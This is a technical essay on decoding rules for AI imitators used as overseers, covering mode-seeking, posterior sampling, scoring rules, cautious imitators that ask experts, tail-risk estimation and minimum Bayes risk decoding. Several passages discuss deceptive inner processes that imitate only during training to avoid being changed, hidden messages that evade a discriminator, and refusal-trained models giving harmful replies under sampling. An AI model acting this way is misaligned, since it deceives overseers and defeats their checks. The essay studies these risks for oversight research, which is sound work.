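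If a model does the rating, the learner's reward also depends on whether the score is the mean or the mode of the model's judgments. When the mode is a tie, as it was for 35% of Llama's comparisons, the learner gets no signal even if the mean would favour one answer. Christiano notes that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by only 0.01, so a learner should still avoid very bad actions. That argument works for random failures, but if a judge model gives a bad action a 51% chance of approval and a good one 90%, rewarding the mode treats them as equal, while rewarding the mean favours the good action.

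### Which schemes depend on the decoder

Imitative amplification is the most exposed to mode-seeking, because it decodes subquestions, answers and verdicts, and then trains on the results. Voting and reliability amplification also need copies whose outputs can differ. A judge whose score is read directly from the probabilities avoids the problem, unless it first writes an explanation using greedy decoding. Approval-based training needs varied answers during training, but the finished model is less sensitive to mode-seeking. A scheme made of small steps, each with one right answer in a fixed form, can safely use low temperatures if the model's most probable answer is nearly always right.

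The evidence for these judgements is uneven. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues directly compared the mode with the mean, but they used general-purpose judges rather than imitators of particular experts. Meyerson and colleagues showed that voting can prevent errors from accumulating, but only for a puzzle with a known strategy. The claims about bland subquestions, repeated distillation and the mode of HCH are theoretical. Researchers could test them by running the same amplification procedure on a language model with ancestral sampling and then with greedy decoding, and comparing how often planted flaws still reach the final verdict after several rounds.

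## Sampling from the predicted expert

The simplest alternative to seeking the mode is posterior sampling, which draws an answer at random from the model's predicted distribution over the expert's answers. For a language model, this means ancestral sampling of a complete reply. In the original code review, posterior sampling flags the flaw 60% of the time, and its density ratio against the model is 1 for every reply. It can't remove an expert's mistakes as the chess models did, and it represents the expert badly if later training has narrowed the model's distribution. But it is the only decoding rule that gives each answer as often as the model predicts the expert would.

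### What training rewards

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards a model for giving the true probabilities. A different score could lead the model to put all its probability on the mode. Suppose experts object to a proposal 60% of the time, and the model's reward is the probability it gave to what the expert did. If it gives objection a probability of p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

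Log loss can also score the decoder's output. A system that samples from the model produces each reply with the probability the model assigns it, so it scores as well as the model does. A system that always returns the mode gives every other reply a probability of zero, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time the expert gives a different reply.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 Arbital page *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares log scoring ("retrodiction") with adversarial training, in which the imitator has to fool a second model. The second model can catch some obvious failures, such as unsolved Sudoku puzzles when people always solve theirs, but it can miss hidden differences, such as secret messages in the imitator's pictures of cats. Log scoring avoids that problem because any probability the model gives to pictures with messages is taken from the plain pictures that people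 draw. Giving half its probability to pictures with messages would lower its log score by one bit per picture.

A bad log score is hard to interpret. A loss of 50 bits on a reply may mean that the model is poor, or only that the expert could have worded the reply in many ways. Taylor also notes that a model may be unable to learn to give high probability to behaviour that is easy to imitate.

A developer may care more about the expert's verdict than about the wording. Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) points out in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* that the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper. So the developer could add a second log loss for the verdict alone, and the model would still do best by predicting the expert exactly. Unlikelihood training has no such guarantee, which is why it could lower the probability of a repeated word from one half to one third.

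Taylor also considers matching only some features of the expert's behaviour. If the expert's answer is a number, the model could predict its mean and variance and then sample from a bell curve with those values. But suppose an expert estimates that a repair will take one day half the time and nine days the other half. The curve has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, so its most likely value is five days, which the expert never gives, and about 11% of its samples are negative. Taylor warns that a system may be acting dangerously wherever it does the task differently from how a person would.

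### Why faithful imitation may be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be. Cohen and Hutter do, however, see a serious danger in agents trained to be as competent as possible at long-term plans.

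Most of their paper responds to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several of these suppose that some goal-directed process inside the imitator takes control:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction requires choices about where to direct attention, and that whatever makes those choices might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have no reason to model effects outside the computation, since its choices have never had any.
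- Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They reply that a planner only produces a plan, and nothing in the imitator would carry it out.
- Christiano imagined a predictor that takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and may one day insert a harmful message. They reply that leaving out the broadcasters gives a simpler explanation of the same data.
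- David Krueger worried that "do this optimally" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". They reply that no person behaves optimally in the sense of first taking over the world, so the training data distinguishes the two.
- Branwen wrote a story in which a model comes to predict its own actions as those of a superintelligent character. They reply that human authors can't write a plan for taking over the world that would actually work.

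The sixth argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, is that a process with its own goals might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter answer that this process would add only its constant approval of an accurate imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They concede that their answer is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

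Their main argument is weaker for an imitator with abilities no person has had, because no records exist of how people use such abilities. The argument applies to plain imitation, not to a reward-driven search that stays close to an imitator.

The argument applies to samples but not modes, because it relies on the system being hard to distinguish from a person. One "Looks good" could have come from either the expert or a mode-seeking imitator. But the expert would write it in ten separate reviews in a row only about once in 1.6 billion times, so ten such replies would reveal the imitator. Repeated samples from an accurate model would not reveal it in this way.

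The good historical record of human behaviour is also weak evidence that modes are safe. If none of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived gained total control, the chance that a person does so is probably below about one in 30 billion. A sampler with a density ratio near 1 would keep the chance about that low. For the coin flips, the mode had a ratio of about 10²², and a ratio that large would push the limit above 1, making it meaningless. The mode may still be harmless, as a blank reply would be.

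### One expert or a mixture

Suppose a Bayesian imitator assigns equal probability to the expert being a strict reviewer, who flags changes like this one 90% of the time, and a lenient one, who flags them 30% of the time. The imitator could pick one of these reviewers at random and answer as that reviewer would, or it could average the two predictions and sample from the result. For a single reply, the two methods are equivalent because both flag the change with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

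Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues note in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that picking a hypothesis first, a method called Thompson sampling, is often easier to compute because it avoids averaging over all the hypotheses.

With two similar reviews, it matters what the imitator does after the first:

| Method | Chance of flagging both |
|---|---|
| Pick one hypothesis and follow it for both reviews | 45% |
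| Sample from the average, treating the first reply as evidence about the expert | 45% |
| Sample from the average without updating | 36% |

In the second method, flagging the first change raises the weight of the strict hypothesis to 75%, which also raises the chance of a second flag to 75%. This gives the same result as following one hypothesis throughout, provided no outside information arrives between the replies. A language model does something similar within a single reply, so the reply should read as if one reviewer wrote it.

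The methods differ when new information arrives. If the engineer replies that the suspect function no longer exists, only an imitator that updates its hypothesis can take this into account.

Picking a new hypothesis at every step can also make learning take exponentially longer than it would under the best possible strategy, as *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) points out. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses recommend different actions, and an agent learns nothing until it takes the same action ten times in a row. An agent that picks again at every step needs about 1,000 steps on average, while one that keeps its hypothesis needs ten. The paper suggests keeping the same hypothesis for several steps at a time.

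### Treating one's own choices as evidence

Updating on its own replies is harmless for an imitator if its hypotheses are only about the expert's style, but it can lead to serious errors if the expert had knowledge about the world that the imitator lacks.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator trained on records of the expert, but without information about the prize's location, opens each box half the time. Once it opens a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the box that the expert opened in the records always contained one. The real chance is still 50%, and Ortega and colleagues call the imitator's error a self-delusion.

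To avoid it, the imitator should treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a). If θ is what the expert knows, a is the action and o is the outcome, the two ways of updating are:

Own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Own action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The term P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knew θ would take that action. The imitator chose without knowing θ, so its choice is not evidence about θ, and the second formula omits the term. The imitator then learns only from the outcomes of its actions.

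In a second example, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Ortega and colleagues ran an imitator six times, for 20 rounds each. In three runs, it treated its own choices as evidence when updating, and it settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. In the remaining three, it treated its choices as interventions, and it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

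If the imitator treats its own choice as evidence, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is better than any given alternative by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third. The two updates together double the odds, so the imitator gets stuck because it becomes more confident in an arm even when the arm pays nothing.

A similar error could occur in a code review if the expert ran the program and the imitator only read the code. Suppose the imitator happens to write that the export function is broken. Experts who wrote this had usually seen the function fail, so the imitator will probably say yes if an engineer asks whether it is sure. If developers then add the conversation to the training data, a later model may learn the same mistake.

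According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small when the imitator's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, for instance when both see the same test results. Otherwise, they propose training with an expert present. The imitator acts, the expert says what they would have done in the same situation, and the imitator is scored by log loss on the expert's answer. Recordings of experts aren't enough, because once the imitator does something different, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

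### Drawing many answers

Sampling several times can bring out a concern that the expert would raise only occasionally. If only 20% of the model's probability is on replies that flag the flaw, a single sample will probably miss it, but ten samples contain at least one flag about 89% of the time. In general, an output with probability q appears at least once in k draws with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

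The cost is that the same formula applies to harmful outputs:

| Probability per draw | 10 draws | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

False alarms add up too. If the imitator wrongly flags sound code 5% of the time, ten samples contain at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and someone has to check it.

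Ten independent samples also differ from ten answers by one expert. Suppose the 20% is an average over two equally likely hypotheses: the expert flags the flaw 40% of the time under one and never notices it under the other. Ten independent samples have an 89% chance of containing at least one flag, but ten answers from the real expert have only about a 50% chance. So a density ratio of 1 for each reply doesn't guarantee a ratio of 1 for the whole set. This difference may be an advantage for an overseer, since the samples can include concerns that only some plausible versions of the expert would raise.

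### Estimating the risk of rare outputs

Widely used models answer so many questions that even very rare outputs will appear. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 such requests, with no tricks to get around the refusals, and another model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

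| Model | One greedy reply | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These results show that a developer who tests a model with greedy decoding and then releases it with sampling could miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harm. They don't show that sampling is up to 60 times as harmful as greedy decoding, because the second column gives each model 10,000 chances to fail. The risk to someone who asks once is the average probability of a harmful reply.

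Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of the reply, q(y) is the altered model's, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The weight p(y) / q(y) is the inverse of the altered model's density ratio. For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, and one in ten of the altered model's. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate is about one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is 95%.

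The team built the altered model by calculating the difference between the network's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference while the model was writing. They kept the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions, or by returning to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

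The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of samples most when the behaviour was rare.

Small changes in wording had large effects on estimated risk. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million, but 19% for the worst paraphrase. A single estimate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. But estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst risk among the remaining 70% fairly well.

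The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. The tests covered only single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning. They also used general assistants rather than imitators of particular experts, so they don't show how often an imitated reviewer would approve something dangerous. The same method could estimate that frequency with a reliable judge of such approvals.

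### An imitator that asks for help

To avoid reproducing a model's errors, the cautious learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, acts alone only to the extent that its leading hypotheses about the expert agree:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
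2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and asks the expert with whatever probability is left over.

Across the strict and lenient reviewers above, the lowest probability of a warning is 30% and the lowest probability of approval is 10%. The imitator therefore warns 30% of the time, approves 10% of the time and asks the expert the other 60%. It updates its hypotheses only on the expert's actions, so its own choices don't count as evidence about the expert.

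If the top set includes the true hypothesis, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the expert would be. This is stronger than a density ratio of 1 against a model, because the comparison is with the real expert. The ratio can exceed 1 when the expert's answers are also counted. If the real expert is lenient, the imitator gives a warning on its own 30% of the time and defers 60% of the time, and the expert warns in 30% of those deferred cases. Warnings then appear 48% of the time instead of 30%, a ratio of 1.6.

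Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true hypothesis has initial weight w, the top set always includes it with probability at least 1 − α/w. This is at least 99.9% when α is a thousand times smaller than w. They also prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time, although the total number of questions may be infinite. Finally, they bound KL(imitator ‖ expert), the direction of KL divergence that ordinary imitation leaves unbounded, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

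Their theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause events that would be unlikely with the expert in charge. The limit approaches zero as those events become less likely under the expert, but so slowly that the theorem establishes a principle more than a usable safety margin. Suppose there are two possible actions, w is 1%, α is a thousandth of that, and the imitator runs for 1,000 steps. The limit is then below 100% only for events whose probability under the expert is less than one in a number with over 70 million digits.

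The imitator did much better in a toy example, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if their recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made an average of about 487 queries per run, and no client left. That is about 1.5% of all steps, or 4% of those where a client wanted a recommendation.

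### Why it is not yet practical

The guarantees require the true expert to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. Someone also has to choose α without knowing w. And an imitator of a real person would have to track an enormous number of hypotheses, which is not yet feasible.

The imitator might also have to ask too many questions. Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and Christiano replied with a difficult case. Suppose there are N equally plausible hypotheses, and at each of N decisions one of them disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis might be the true expert, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions would grow in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thinks w is probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

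Cohen considered this case unrealistic, since early questions would usually rule out many hypotheses at once. The main difficulty would be hypotheses that predict the expert well and then deliberately make one harmful error. Cohen expected these to be more complex than the truth, because they have to compute both what the expert would do and when to deviate. Christiano was less sure, because if the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, a deceptive one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, and there could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive rivals.

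Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a version that asks less often. Suppose the harmful hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε, and the true one has a weight of at least δ. When there are two possible actions, the imitator acts if the hypotheses favouring one outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, or if none favour the other. Otherwise it asks. It asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. Christiano agreed that this answered the objection for experts who always act the same way in the same situation, but thought that ε/δ could still be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also noted that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running many at once could require much more computation.

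A related but more practical approach compares a few existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and is more likely to accept the reply if the other models also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing after a set number of attempts, it declines to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends this by using failed attempts to identify unsafe models and exclude them. These methods don't need a list of every possible expert, but they need enough safe models whose likely replies overlap. Such overlap is hard to get in detailed code reviews, because two models can agree on a flaw but word their warnings differently.

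## Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing the answer closest to the rest

A single sample from an imitator may be one of its worst replies, and the mode may be a reply the expert hardly ever gives. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is meant to avoid both problems by drawing many samples and returning the one that agrees best with the others. In the original code review, it would return a review that flags the flaw. But it also discards anything that only a minority of the samples contain, which may include the warning an overseer needs.

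### Expected utility

The method comes from decision theory. Let u(h, r) be the utility of giving the reply h when r would have been the right reply. In translation, for instance, u could be a score for how closely two translations match. If the expert's probabilities were known, the best reply to a question x would be the one with the highest expected utility:

h* = the reply h that maximises Σ P_expert(r | x) × u(h, r)

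The sum is over every reply r the expert might give. "Risk" in the method's name means expected loss, which is the negative of expected utility.

Nobody knows the expert's probabilities, so MBR decoding uses the model's. Nobody can add up every possible reply either, so Eikema and Aziz proposed estimating the sum from ancestral samples:

1. Draw N replies from the model.
2. Compare each reply with all the others, and average the utilities.
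3. Return the reply with the highest average.

The samples therefore serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer. Repeated replies should stay in the list, because their frequency is how the model's probabilities enter the calculation.

The method is older than neural language models. Speech researchers used it in the 1990s and translation researchers from the early 2000s, as Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) recount in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They also list three ways it can fail. The model's distribution may differ from the human one, the utility function may be unreliable when it compares a candidate with a poor sample instead of a good human answer, and people may dislike the highest-scoring answer.

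Comparing every candidate with every other takes a lot of computation. If generating a reply takes G units of computation and comparing two takes U, the total for N candidates is roughly GN + UN². Thirty candidates require 870 comparisons, and 1,000 require about a million. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) notes that faster versions reduce the second term to about UN log N, and suggests starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the winner stops changing.

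### From the mode to majority voting

The method's output depends heavily on the utility function. Suppose the utility is 1 when two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a reply is then its probability, so the best reply is the mode. MAP decoding is thus a special case of MBR decoding in which a reply gets no credit for saying the same thing as another in different words.

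| Utility of h when r is right | Best answer |
|---|---|
| 1 if the texts are identical | The mode |
| 1 if the final answers are the same | The most common final answer |
| Minus the squared difference between two numbers | The mean |
| Minus the number of items on which two lists differ | The items that appear in at least half of the lists |

The second row describes self-consistency, a popular method in which a model writes several chains of reasoning and a program returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that this is MBR decoding. That helps explain why self-consistency works better with sampled replies than with beam search outputs, since ancestral samples give an unbiased estimate of how common each answer is.

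In the code review example, the utility could be 1 when two replies reach the same verdict and 0 otherwise. A warning then has an expected utility of 0.60, an approval 0.32 and a blank reply 0.08, so with enough samples, MBR decoding flags the flaw every time. The sixty wordings of the warning now count together, which removes the advantage "Looks good" had from having only one wording. All the warnings tie, so choosing among them would require a second utility function, such as similarity of wording.

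Bertsch and colleagues observe that MBR decoding can be seen as a search for the mode of some feature of the text, rather than of the text itself. In the code review, that feature is the verdict. This is an improvement only if the most common verdict is the one to act on.

### The loss of minority answers

Now suppose only 20 of the detailed wordings flag the flaw and the other 60 approve. Counting "Looks good", approvals have a total probability of 0.72, warnings 0.20 and blanks 0.08. Approval has the highest expected utility, so the method approves every time once N is large. A single sample would flag the flaw in one review out of five.

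With five candidates, the method returns a warning about 9% of the time if it breaks ties at random, even though at least one of the five is a warning 67% of the time. With 30 candidates, the set will nearly always include a warning, but the method will almost never return one.

A badly chosen utility function can even discard a majority view. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models that mark mistakes in translations, which is close to an overseer's job. The usual utility function measures how much two sets of marks overlap, and it gives zero whenever one reply marks a mistake and the other marks none. Suppose 40% of replies mark nothing, and the other 60% all mark a mistake but overlap by only half on average. If two empty replies count as a perfect match, an empty reply scores 0.40 and a typical reply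 that marks a mistake scores 0.30. The empty reply wins because empty replies are all identical while the others differ, which is also why "Looks good" was the mode.

Lyu and colleagues replaced this function with one that gives partial credit. If a sentence has 100 characters, a reply that marks ten of them as a major error now scores about 0.90 instead of zero when compared with an empty reply. With large sets of candidates, this version located mistakes significantly better than the most probable reply or a majority vote. But it doesn't help the 60% in the example above, because marks that overlap by half differ from one another about as much as they differ from an empty reply.

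### At most N times likelier

MBR decoding has a simple safety property. It can return a reply only if that reply is among the N samples. If the model gives the reply y with probability p(y), the chance that y is among them is never more than N × p(y), because each draw adds at most p(y). So if Q(y) is the probability that the method returns y,

Q(y) ≤ N × p(y)

The density ratio is therefore at most N for any utility function. With 30 candidates, a harmful reply that the model gives once in a million samples would appear at most 30 times in a million, even if the utility function always ranked it first. The KL divergence from the model is at most ln N, or about 3.4 nats for 30 candidates.

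In the biased coin example, if utility is the number of flips on which two sequences agree, all heads has the highest expected utility as well as the highest probability. But the method can choose only from the sequences it has sampled, so even with a perfect estimate of expected utility, the best of 30 would have about 70 heads on average. That is ten more than usual, but a real coin does produce such sequences.

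The bound limits how much likelier a reply can become but not how much rarer, so a warning useful to an overseer can vanish. The bound is also relative to the distribution the samples come from, so it does not cover the effect of lowering the sampling temperature. In the second version of the code review, suppose the warnings start with "There" and the detailed approvals with "This". Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 would cut the warnings from 20% to about 2.5%, and 30 candidates would contain no warning nearly half the time.

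### Translation, chat and speech

Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics, which are networks that score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, as the utility function. Some of these metrics learn from human ratings. The team drew 1,000 samples for each sentence of an English–German news test, and professional translators marked the errors in the resulting translations, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones.

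| Translation | Error score | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | −11.5 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | −11.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings | 1.57 | −18.7 |
| Human | 0.39 | −38.0 |

The best machine translations were much less probable than those from beam search, and human translations were even less probable. In one German example, an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", while human translators wrote "predictably" or "on cue". But when the metric was YiSi, a neural metric that had not been trained on ratings, the error score rose to 2.45, worse than that of beam search.

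In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) extended the method from translation to everyday requests. They drew 30 replies from each of five Llama chat models at a temperature of 0.3. Their utility function was Prometheus, a seven-billion-parameter judge model that scores one reply from 1 to 5 using another as its reference. The method raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding, and the average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by 0.28.

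Best-of-N, in which the same judge scores each reply alone and the highest score wins, gained only 1.7 points and 0.13. Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding does better because judges are more accurate when they have an answer to compare with, and because averaging over 30 comparisons reduces the effect of individual mistakes. With a larger Llama judge, best-of-N gained just 0.06 on MT-Bench, while MBR decoding gained 0.41. Most of the benefit came from the first 20 candidates, and it was larger for writing than for reasoning.

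To avoid making all those comparisons on every request, they also trained models on the results. They used the method to rank 12 replies to each prompt, then trained the model to favor the highest-ranked reply over the lowest. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate under greedy decoding rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, slightly above the 13.6% it had reached with MBR decoding before this training.

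Training a model on MBR outputs is attractive for chatbots but riskier for amplification. If the model learned to reproduce those outputs exactly, each round could multiply the density ratio by 12, and the bound after three rounds would be 1,728. In the second code review, one round with a same-verdict utility would cut the warnings from 20% to about 2%. Later users couldn't get them back by sampling, because the model would hardly ever produce them.

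Speech recognition gives clearer evidence, since a transcript is either right or wrong. Jinnai tested several models on recordings of people reading books aloud. With the largest Whisper model, beam search got about 3.6% of words wrong. MBR decoding reduced this to 3.1% with four candidates and 2.9% with 64. When Jinnai added loud background noise, MBR decoding with 64 candidates cut the errors from about 8% to 5.7%. But with two models outside the Whisper family, beam search did at least as well as MBR decoding with eight candidates.

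The method also failed badly on recordings of meetings, where the error rate rose from 38% to 57%. Many of these utterances were only a word or two long. The utility function was BLEU, which finds no overlap between "yeah" and "yes", so it gave the method little basis for choosing between candidates. Jinnai also warns that MBR decoding finds the centre of the model's distribution. If a model tends to write sentences that are too short, the central sentence will be too short as well.

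### Compromises between different answers

The reply closest to all the others may not be a good example of any kind of reply. For example, minimizing squared error gives the mean, which is five days for the earlier repair estimates of one day or nine. Choosing only from the samples rules out five days, since no sample gives that estimate, but a sampled text can still be a subtler compromise between kinds of reply.

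Suppose 50% of a reviewer's replies to a change are warnings, 46% are approvals, and 4% are vague enough to be read either way. Let the utility be 1 between replies of the same kind, 0 between a warning and an approval, and 0.7 between a vague reply and either of them. The expected utility is then about 0.53 for a warning, 0.49 for an approval and 0.71 for a vague reply. Minimum Bayes risk decoding would favour a vague reply whenever it sampled one, even though the reviewer rarely writes them.

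In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) give the example of a prompt about a customer's faulty router that asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement. Ordinary MBR decoding picks a reply that mixes the two. To see how common this is, they built 3,000 sets of replies, each containing replies that differed in emotion, purpose or format, and checked whether the reply MBR picked was also the best of its own kind. It was in only 36% of cases with one common similarity metric and 48% with another.

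They tried three remedies:

- ignoring comparisons between replies that are very different
- grouping the replies and choosing only from the largest group
- giving more weight to comparisons between replies of the same kind.

On single questions from MT-Bench, the first remedy raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, according to a judge model. In longer conversations it lowered the win rate slightly, and on AlpacaEval none of the remedies changed the win rate by more than half a point.

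The second remedy has a drawback for an overseer, because it removes the warnings before any comparison if approvals form the largest group. Eikema and colleagues accept that a compromise is sometimes appropriate, as when the honest answer is that it could be either of two things. A reviewer torn between approving and objecting may well be in that position.

### Answers assembled from parts

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann allow answers that aren't among the sampled replies. They convert each reply into a simpler form, such as a list of items, and calculate the best possible answer in that form. For lists, that answer consists of the items that appear in at least half of the replies.

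They tested this on four open models with 20 samples each. On questions with several right answers, one 12-billion-parameter model's lists differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.71 items under greedy decoding. The difference fell to 0.67 when the method chose the best sample and to 0.60 when it assembled a new list. On questions with a single answer, where the method is just majority voting, it made almost no difference.

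Assembling an answer can leave out more than voting does. Suppose a change has three separate flaws, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. About 78% of reviews would then mention at least one flaw, but the assembled review would list none, because no single flaw appears in half of the reviews. Tomov and colleagues describe the same effect with a question about which oceans border the United States. If three replies each name a different ocean, the best answer by this measure is an empty list. They regard this as a sensible way to abstain, but in a code review an empty list means approval.

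An assembled answer may also be one that the model would never give, so the density ratio no longer has any limit.

Their other proposal, which is more useful for oversight, is to use the expected loss of the best answer to measure how much the samples disagree. A system can use this measure to decide when to ask a person. In the example with three flaws, the expected loss is 1.2 items, which strongly suggests that an empty list is incomplete. In four of the five settings, this measure predicted answer quality better than the alternatives. When there is one right answer, a high expected loss proves that the model's replies are far from it on average. However, a low expected loss doesn't prove that they are close, because the replies may all share the same mistake.

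### Metric bias

The main objection to MBR decoding is that it favours replies that the utility function overrates, because it picks whichever reply scores best. Bertsch and colleagues give examples from translation. Using BLEU leads to sentences that are too short, and using COMET, a neural metric, leads to more mistakes in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

Researchers had assumed they could avoid this by choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with many different metrics. Human raters then assessed 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

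Choosing answers with a single metric generally gave no improvement over greedy decoding. In some cases the results scored significantly better on several other neural metrics, but the raters found them significantly worse. Metrics trained on similar data evidently share some faults, so agreement between them is weak evidence of quality.

In one Chinese story, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller says "not yet" and promises to ship it that afternoon. Two metrics led to a fluent but wrong translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The same pattern appeared in the ratings for Chinese user reviews. When the utility function was Google's MetricX, the score for fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22, while the score for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that these metrics compare a translation only with other samples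 and never with the source, so a fluent mistake that many samples share will score well.

Freitag and colleagues probably succeeded earlier because greedy translations were clumsier then, so better fluency outweighed the loss of accuracy. By 2024 there was little fluency left to gain. The newer study had only one rater for each translation and tested a single translation model, so its result may not apply everywhere. It may still be relevant to an overseer, whose mistakes are also likely to be fluent.

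The best reply to the objection is to combine metrics. When Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, the raters clearly preferred the results to those of greedy decoding. One such combination came first in five of the six language pairs. Combining metrics works to the extent that they have different faults, and judge models often have the same faults.

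Jinnai's results are also somewhat reassuring, because the final measure was a count of wrong words, which the method did not optimise directly. The evidence for instruction following is weaker because one language model chose the replies and another graded them, although Wu and colleagues report that human ratings supported their results.

Metric bias is also milder than the effects of training a model for reward, because the choice is limited to N samples and a reply that scores better than it should must first appear among them. With 128 candidates this gave little protection, though, because plausible mistranslations are common.

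### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

Counting agreement treats every disagreement as equally bad. For an overseer, approving a dangerous change is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and the utility function can reflect this. For example, it could assign −10 for approving a change the sampled expert would have flagged, −1 for flagging a change the expert would have approved, and 0 when the verdicts match.

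In the second version of the code review, approvals have a probability of 0.72 and warnings 0.20. Approving now has an expected utility of −10 × 0.20 = −2.0, and flagging has −1 × 0.72 = −0.72, so the method flags the change even though most of the samples are approvals. With these utilities, it flags a change whenever warnings make up more than one in eleven of the verdicts.

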